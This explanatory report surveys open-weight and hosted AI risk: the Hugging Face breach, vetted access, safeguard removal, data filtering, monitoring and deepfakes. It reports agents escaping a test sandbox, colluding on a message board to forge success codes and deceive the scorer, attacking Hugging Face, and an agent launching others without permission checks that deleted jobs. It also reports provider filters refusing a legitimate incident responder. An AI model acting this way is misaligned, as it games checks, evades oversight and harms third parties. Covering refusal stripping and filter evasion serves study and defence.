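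Anthropic did not monitor some internal AI use at all. One employee whose use it did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how staff discovered the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

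### The Hugging Face breach

Closed models carried out the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Closed models also would not help the victim, but an open-weight model did. The break-in began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in test environments meant to isolate them from the internet. It had switched off the filters that its customers face to measure the models' full ability.

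*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Some of the tasks were impossible. On July 8, an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task by legitimate means set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting on the board and had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. Their written reasoning showed concern that the automatic scorer would reject such cheating, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

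OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence of events:

- **June 27:** A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the test environment. Staff traced it to the hacking test and decided that they did not need to stop it.
- **July 5:** After the package store failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on July 7.
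- **July 8–9:** Agents reached the internet through another, previously unknown flaw in the store.
- **July 10–13:** Agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and uploaded datasets designed to exploit its servers. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's data-processing systems and copied four private code repositories.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
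- **July 19–20:** A new alert led OpenAI to examine its agents. It found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.
- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Staff then wanted a model to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

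#### What the breach shows about accidents

Closed release did not prevent this accident, because the models got out of a test, where they lacked the safeguards of a public service. OpenAI says its normal filters would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe, and its new system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them about its own products and with hindsight, and METR and Redwood did not assess them. Staff also saw the June alert and let the test continue, which suggests that better detection alone would not have been enough.

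The same commentary reports similar incidents later that month, when AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

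OpenAI's control of the weights did help afterwards. By July 25, it had stopped running the prototype. If others had held copies, OpenAI could not have shut those down. Its records also helped to identify the attacker. If a criminal had used an open-weight model on private machines, no provider would have had records to match Hugging Face's.

#### What it shows about refusals

The filters blocked Hugging Face because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The same list of commands can help one person repair a server and another break into it. A filter better at recognising dangerous text would not solve this, because the text really was dangerous and the provider needed to know who was asking and why.

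SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out that safeguards caused trouble on both sides of the incident. OpenAI had removed them from models that went on to attack, while other providers applied them to a company under attack. Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software, though a single incident does not show how often filters stop defenders. Hugging Face stated that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures".

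#### What it shows about open weights

The open-weight model did not refuse Hugging Face's requests, and it kept sensitive data inside the company. A hosted model with looser rules for approved defenders would also have accepted the requests, but the data would have left the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. This is good advice for a company with powerful machines and skilled engineers, but many small hospitals have neither.

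Although Hugging Face makes its money from distributing open models, its account of the breach is convincing evidence that a published model can help a defender when the hosted models it has tried will not. The breach does not show that publishing weights is safe. An attacker could have used GLM-5.2 too, and before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using a hosted or an open-weight model.

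### Vetted access as a remedy

Vetted access gives approved users abilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. It addresses a cause of wrongful refusals, because the provider learns who the user is before judging the request. Anthropic's vetted-access programme for hacking abilities is Project Glasswing, through which it shared Mythos with selected organisations in 2026. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the public gets Fable 5, which has broad filters, while invited organisations get Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions.

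Anthropic reported that the early members found more than 10,000 flaws. That number is large, but it does not show how many of the flaws were serious, how many the software's makers have fixed or how many a cheaper model would have found.

The programme left out many people who defend software, including the volunteer maintainers antirez had spoken up for. Hugging Face's chief executive responded to the breach by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). An invitation-only programme is especially unhelpful to an organisation that discovers during an attack that it needs access. Hugging Face's intruder worked over a weekend, when a provider may have nobody to review an application.

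Widening access makes abuse more likely. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious and vetting catches none of them, a programme with 300 members will probably have no attackers, but one with 100,000 will have about ten. (These numbers are also invented.) Providers can limit the damage by logging approved users' work and giving each user only the abilities they need. For instance, a maintainer could have permission to test her own project but not other people's websites.

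Even a small vetted-access programme can let in unauthorised users. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, closed the route the same day and found that nobody had accessed the weights. Vetted access is still safer than releasing the weights, because Anthropic could end the contractors' access but could not have recalled a downloaded copy.

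Vetted access would be a better remedy if providers approved security teams, including volunteers, before an emergency and gave reasons when they rejected an applicant. The provider would still decide who counts as a defender, and some applicants may be its competitors. Organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company would still need model weights.

### The cost to privacy

Monitoring requires providers to keep and sometimes read conversations, nearly all of which are innocent. In the earlier example, the provider stores 10 million conversations to find 100. If staff read everything the first screen flags, they read about 10,000 innocent conversations. The second check reduces that to about 100, so better screening protects privacy as well as saving time. But the provider still stores the logs, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

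Reviewers may learn a great deal because people tell chatbots about their work. This is how OpenAI's investigators saw Russian operatives' updates to their bosses. A lawyer or doctor may reveal equally sensitive information about clients or patients, and a false alarm could lead a stranger to read it.

Providers want to keep logs because some misuse becomes visible only over time. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose current terms let them avoid storage. It argues that hacking campaigns and weapons projects may consist of many requests that each look harmless. It also says it has caught several attacks on its customers, made through stolen accounts or access keys, only by comparing requests over a longer period. Customers therefore get some protection in return for the lost privacy, but the commentary on Anthropic's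 risk report predicts that some heavily regulated organisations will leave.

A provider can make monitoring less intrusive by deleting unflagged conversations quickly, limiting which employees may read the rest and recording each time they do. But with faster deletion, investigators who discover a campaign in its third month will have lost the evidence from the first two. Providers could also let trusted customers keep the logs themselves and search them on request, but a criminal who had taken over a customer's systems might delete the logs.

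## Whether safeguards built into published weights last

A hosted model's filters are separate programs, so the downloadable weights do not include them. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, which helps an honest company protect its customers, but a person who wants harmful answers will leave the filter out. OpenAI warned businesses adopting gpt-oss that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products.

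After publication, the only safeguards a developer can count on are those in the weights. There are three ways to put them there:

- train the model to refuse harmful requests;
- alter the finished model so that it loses hazardous knowledge and resists relearning it;
- keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

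### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training comes near the end of a model's development. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it does so reliably. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can undo it.

OpenAI tried to remove the safeguards from gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. Afterwards, the model refused almost none of these requests and maintained its performance on a test of graduate-level science.

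Further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore make it less cautious without noticing. Refusal training is still useful for the many people who run a model unmodified, but it is a poor defence against anyone willing to look for an "uncensored" copy.

### Making a finished model resist change

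A more ambitious approach tries to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. In unlearning, developers train a finished model to do badly on a hazardous subject while preserving its other abilities. A related method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal calculations when the subject comes up.

Researchers often measure a safeguard's resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of text. *Open Technical Problems* reports that attackers can undo leading methods within dozens of steps, and that the best have withstood only several hundred in independent tests. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

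This is probably because these methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopaedia text unrelated to hazardous biology.

### Never teaching the hazardous material

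O'Brien and Casper's team, which included researchers from EleutherAI and AISI, removed hazardous text before training so that little hazardous knowledge could later be recovered from the models. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on all the text and others on versions without documents related to biological weapons. To avoid creating a danger, they tested the models on substitute knowledge that is related to the real hazard but fairly harmless.

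The filter had two stages. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen", and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after training. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities, and fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

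Ten thousand steps is a modest obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect that finding good text to train on would be harder. Their attack used an existing set of 24,453 documents, whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on that and related datasets and tests. A truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

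The tests have limits too. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers relied on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The team therefore used a version that left out questions other models could guess from the answer options alone.

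#### Results since Deep Ignorance

Rathi and Radford (2026) later made the filters more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. An otherwise harmless page may contain a few revealing sentences, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford, an independent researcher, tested filtering of training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they filtered out only the medical parts of documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of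 the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability hardly changed, but the model lost more in biology, the subject closest to medicine, than with filtering alone. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's training text.

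| Safeguard | Source | Largest model | Retraining withstood | Cost to ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion weights | One extra round of training removed nearly all refusals | Not reported |
| Unlearning and similar methods | *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* | Various | Dozens of steps; several hundred at best | Often high for the most resistant methods |
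| Filtering documents | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | None observed in unrelated subjects |
| Filtering tokens | Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | About ten times as much as unlearning | None noticeable |
| Filtering and suppression | Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Slight overall, larger in biology |

The token counts in the table are not comparable, because each team had its own test of when the knowledge had returned. The ranking of the methods is more reliable. O'Brien and Casper also led *Open Technical Problems*, so their low opinion of unlearning is not independent of their support for filtering. However, the other two teams also found unlearning easy to reverse.

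Mild filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without that halving. O'Brien's team filtered much more aggressively, which may explain their different result, but developers seldom publish enough about their filters for outsiders to check.

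Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not consistently protect against abusive text or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, neither of which takes specialist knowledge. It is also difficult to apply to hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software and to defend it. Filtering is the longest-lasting safeguard, but it is therefore least proven in hacking, where published models have come closest to the best closed ones.

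### When the user supplies the missing information

Filtering a subject out of the training data keeps a model from learning it, but the model can still understand text about it. If a user pastes in a scientific paper or connects the model to a search engine, the model can find the answer there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered models lacked the knowledge to do well when they saw only the questions, but both filtered and unfiltered models did well when they also saw the summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, because it disrupts a model's ability to process a subject as well as its memory of it. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

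This weakness matters less if the user could have managed without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly. However, a model can read far more than a person, and in many languages.

The test was also easy because each summary contained the answer. A long project requires judging which papers matter, noticing mistakes and combining findings. Human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, and a model that knows nothing of the field may have the same handicap as a novice. *Open Technical Problems* reported no known direct test of this in large models. If the handicap is large, filtering will be more useful than the results on the 1,000 questions suggest.

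### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Because safeguards in the weights may not last, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss after removing them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

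They compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

- **Biology:** The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.
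- **Hacking:** Extra training made little difference. The model stayed below o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

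Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models probably made it look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way. OpenAI's tests may also have understated the danger, because the training data covered only some of the relevant skills and, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker might gain more by putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

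METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a confidentiality agreement and within a narrow scope set by OpenAI. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to set clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider better-funded attackers, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result for others to build on.

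#### The objection that the standard moves

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the High level, and whether the model was much better at biology than the open-weight models already available. The baseline for the second question rises as other open-weight models improve, so small increases in risk can add up. A model that would have failed this comparison in August 2025 could pass a year later just because the other models had improved.

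Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made this objection themselves. They warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements", and they advise developers to consider total risk as well as added risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a similar weakness. It requires more testing the closer a model comes to the best closed models, so the same ability gets less scrutiny as closed models improve. OpenAI's High level could serve as a limit that does not depend on competitors, but while its criteria remain private, outsiders cannot check whether the limit has moved.

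### Biological models as a test case

Some developers of specialised biological models have excluded data on dangerous organisms from training and then published the weights. Scientists can therefore check whether the models continue to lack the abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent.

A genome model learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter in a sequence. A protein model often learns by filling in amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that its developers have hidden. With enough training, either kind can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and some can generate new sequences.

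Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, can assess mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without extra training for the task. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the developers released the model's weights, code and training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes how scientists used fine-tuning to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. ScienceBlog reports that 16 of the designs, or about 5.6%, worked in the laboratory. Being able to fine-tune the model is therefore part of its scientific value, but it also lets users get around the safeguards.

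#### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. They said they wanted to avoid spreading the ability "to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the team made sure the model would not give productive answers about these pathogens.

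ESM3-open is the published version of the protein model ESM3. Its developers removed viral sequences from the training data, along with sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List, a US government list of especially dangerous organisms and poisons. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

Both exclusions weakened the models as intended. Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, according to ScienceBlog. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but lost little performance elsewhere.

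Researchers who study disease need these same abilities. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies could help a vaccine designer prepare for the next variant, or help someone make a virus harder to stop. Black and colleagues, several of whom work on health security at Johns Hopkins University, warn that limiting the models may slow vaccine design, which is most urgent during an epidemic. A virologist whose laboratory has the skills and computing power can restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model, but so can an attacker with the same resources.

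#### Whether the excluded abilities return

Black and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. That virus was not in its training data. The test amounts to ranking pairs of mutations, one that helps the virus escape and one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing. The fine-tuned version ranked 59% of pairs correctly, and EVEscape, a tool built for this task, ranked 80% correctly.

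Fine-tuning had therefore only partly restored the ability, and anyone who wanted it would do better with the existing tool. The result may underestimate what fine-tuning can do, because limited computing power forced the researchers to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could process. They also tested only the model's predictions, not its ability to design sequences.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes another test of Evo 2, in which researchers examined the model's internal calculations as well as its output. Princeton CITP's summary, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. A model trained on other biological data may be able to infer something about viruses left out of its training data. If so,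 excluding data limits the model less than its output suggests.

Neither test could show how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training protein models from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering hardly affected the models' predictions of non-viral protein sequences, but it made them worse at viral tasks, and the loss was greater in larger models. The loss was also uneven. For predicting the effects of mutations, the researchers could be confident of a loss in only one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which include HIV.

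When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, the models regained nearly all the lost ability. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but does not last against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data.

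An attacker who wants to restore a biological model that was trained without virus data can download many of the missing sequences from public scientific databases. For filtered language models, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the difficulty of collecting dangerous text would provide protection.

### Controlling access to data and models

If the missing data is the main obstacle to restoring a model, restricting access to it could make the effects of filtering last longer. Some researchers already do this on a small scale. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the text they had filtered out. Black and colleagues left some details out of their paper and share their code only on request. A broader system could give approved scientists access to hazardous data while developers train public models without it.

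Vaccine researchers would then keep the data they need, and most biological data could stay open because only a small part of it is hazardous. But nobody can recall the viral genomes that are already public, any more than a developer can recall published weights. An approval process would also slow down scientists who have good reason to share such data quickly, for example to follow an outbreak across borders. Small laboratories with no staff to handle applications would probably suffer most.

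Controls therefore make more sense for unpublished data, especially measurements that link a virus's genetic sequence to how it spreads or evades immunity. Some measurements of this kind are already public, including the antibody measurements that Black and colleagues used to test Evo 2.

Developers could also reserve dangerous abilities for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest. One training run then produces a public model without the dangerous ability and a complete one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hosted language models, in which the provider connects a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user needs it. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use information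 it is given, which is a weakness once the weights are public but useful when the provider controls that information.

The usual measures of accuracy may be a poor guide for deciding which models to restrict. Black and colleagues point out that a person misusing a model can tolerate many failures. A model that usually produces useless sequences but occasionally produces a viable virus very unlike known ones could be more dangerous than an accurate model that only produces sequences close to known viruses. They want tests that can rule out particular harms with sufficient confidence, though they acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to run them.

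Restricting a model also lets its developer decide which scientists to trust and prevents outsiders from fully checking claims about it. Biologists raised that complaint about AlphaFold 3. Its rapid reconstruction showed that restricting a biological model may delay capable teams only briefly if the data they need is public.

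## What can be monitored after weights are published

Users can undo the safeguards in published weights, so limiting harm depends partly on noticing misuse after release. Several organisations can each see part of what people do with an open-weight model, but nobody can watch every copy.

### What the developer loses sight of

Once the weights are public, the developer receives no information from private copies, so it doesn't know who runs them, how those people have changed the model or what they use it for. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that developers also cannot trace a particular case of misuse to its source, which makes the harm harder to remedy.

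Developers can still gather indirect evidence of how people use a model after its weights are published. A developer that also sells hosted access can monitor its own customers and examine derivative models that people publish. Concordia AI and Z.ai also suggest studying abuse of similar closed models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. This inference is weakest for careful offenders, who may have chosen a private copy because hosted services keep logs.

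### Who else can watch

| Observer | What it can see | What it can do | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Uploaded models, their descriptions, download counts and uploaders' accounts | Remove a model, ban an account or make users apply for access | Copies that people already have or share elsewhere |
| Researchers who track derivative models | Which models people change and how often others copy them | Warn developers and download sites | Changed models that nobody publishes |
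| Companies that host open models | Customers' requests and the answers | Filter requests, close accounts and report crimes | Use on other hosts and private machines |
| Cloud providers that rent out chips | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long | End the rental or give records to the police | Usually what the chips compute; machines that people own |
| Organisations that collect incident reports | Harm that a victim or investigator describes | Spot patterns and warn others | Harm that nobody notices or connects with AI |
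| Hotlines, police and victims' groups | Harmful material and its effects | Get material taken down, support victims and pursue offenders | Material that people keep to themselves |

Download sites have the most direct influence over which models the public can easily find. But by 2025, sites like Hugging Face hosted so many models that they could struggle to identify those that broke their rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer's restrictions on use also don't reliably carry over when someone modifies a model and re-uploads it.

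Companies that host open models can choose to log and filter requests much as closed providers do, but some advertise a lack of filters. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports, for example, that Venice.ai offers Venice Uncensored for $0.20 per million input tokens. The police could ask such a company for its records, but the company is unlikely to look for misuse on its own initiative.

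A cloud provider knows who rents its machines, but usually not what they use them for. Eight chips running for a week could be serving a hospital or fraudsters. Monitoring rentals is also useful mainly for the largest models. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many home computers.

People who run models on private machines with Ollama, a popular free program, sometimes accidentally leave it open to the internet, which makes their machines visible to outsiders. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries. A scan can reveal which models these machines offer, but seldom what their owners use them for, and it misses properly secured machines.

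Incident reports begin with harm that has already happened, but they seldom identify the model used in an attack. The developer of a published model can report only what other people tell it. Incident reports are therefore more useful for warning others about a method of attack than for measuring how much damage one model has done.

### Models with their safeguards removed

10a Labs, a security research company, counted derivative models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It used English, Chinese and Japanese keywords to search Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. That left 12,360 repositories (collections of published files), including 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which can run on less powerful computers.

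Uncensored models became much easier to make in late 2025, when a program called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with one typed command. Doing so had previously required some knowledge of the model's internal workings. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic's release and about 338 per month afterwards.

Deleting an original model achieves little once others have copied it. On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies, mostly made by other people, and one producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies. But three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so a download site could remove many of them by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, including 936 that were in the count. Anyone can still make new copies while the originals remain available.

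On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. It judged 411 of them (25%) to be explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A security team may have good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face did after its July break-in.

These numbers are a poor measure of harm. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so most probably had few users. A program for writing malicious software may be counted but go unused for years, and the count misses private copies, which criminals could use to do serious damage.

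The totals also depend on the definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, calls any language model "uncensored" if it lacks proper content filters and ethical safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. *Malla* (2024), a study of early criminal AI services, even counts OpenAI's closed Davinci-003 as uncensored. Davinci-003 and another closed model wrote better malicious code and scam emails than the open models in the study. Criminals at the time therefore had alternatives to open weights, but OpenAI could shut down Davinci-003 for everyone, and did in January 2024.

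### Watermarks and fingerprints

Hidden signals could make published models easier to trace. A watermark in a model's output helps people recognise text or images that the model produced, while a fingerprint identifies the model itself, so that others can recognise models derived from it.

One common way to watermark text is to adjust how the model chooses words. At each step, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half and makes words from one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half. If 140 do, the text almost certainly has the watermark, because chance would produce such a high count less than once in ten million texts.

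A closed provider runs the watermarking software on its own machines, but anyone who has the weights can run the model with different software and leave the watermark out. Developers can try to avoid this by training the model so that the weights themselves produce the watermark. However, *Open Technical Problems* reports that such watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model. People make these changes for innocent reasons, so a user may erase a watermark without knowing it was there.

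A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question, or by adding a faint pattern to its weights. Researchers can also compare two models without any planted signal, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. This is practical when a developer suspects a particular company of selling its model in breach of the licence.

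Tracing every model on a download site is much harder. 10a Labs' collection has roughly 12,000 models, and comparing every pair in a set that size would take about 72 million comparisons. When *Open Technical Problems* reviewed the established methods, they could not handle merged models, which have several parents. Distilled models are also hard to trace because a model trained on another model's answers has none of that model's weights. Someone can also alter a model to hide its origin.

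Neither fingerprints nor watermarks identify the user. If investigators can query the model behind a scam website or obtain its files, a fingerprint might show that it is a version of Qwen, but they would still have to find out who owns the site. A missing watermark does not rule out AI use, because the offender may have removed it or used a model that never had one.

Few developers appear to use either method. *Open Technical Problems* checked the documentation of ten popular language model families and six image and video models, and found no mention of ways to trace any of them after release. Some developers may use such methods without reporting it.

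Since December 2, 2026, EU rules have required companies to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule should help people recognise images from companies that obey it, but it will help less with images from somebody running a modified model at home.

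### Sexual images made without consent

Fake sexual images of real people are a good test of monitoring because both open and closed models have produced them on a large scale. The harm is also easier to observe than harm from hacking, because victims or outside researchers can sometimes find the images.

#### Downloadable models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the public descriptions of thousands of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another download site, and identified almost 35,000 derivative image models made to depict particular individuals. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

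Most people with the right computer could adapt an open image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, to generate images that look like a particular person. The usual technique is to train a small add-on for the model, which takes as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Downloads averaged about 430 per model, but they don't measure how many sexual images were made. Many of the descriptions signalled an intention to make such images, but other models may have had different uses. The download site has no record of private use.

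Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The payment companies could make Civitai change its rules but had no way to recall files that users already had.

Some misuse happens on machines that a hosting company controls. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested popular image-editing tools that run on Hugging Face's cloud service. Seven of the top nine removed a woman's clothes in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Hugging Face could require filters on the tools it runs, even though it can't control what people do with a downloaded model.

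Some evidence of misuse comes from hotlines. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child abuse imagery and gets it removed, has found that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such imagery with AI, according to *Open Technical Problems*. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. That is strong evidence of a rapid increase, though better detection could explain part of it. The count does not show how many people made the videos, and analysts often cannot tell which model an offender used.

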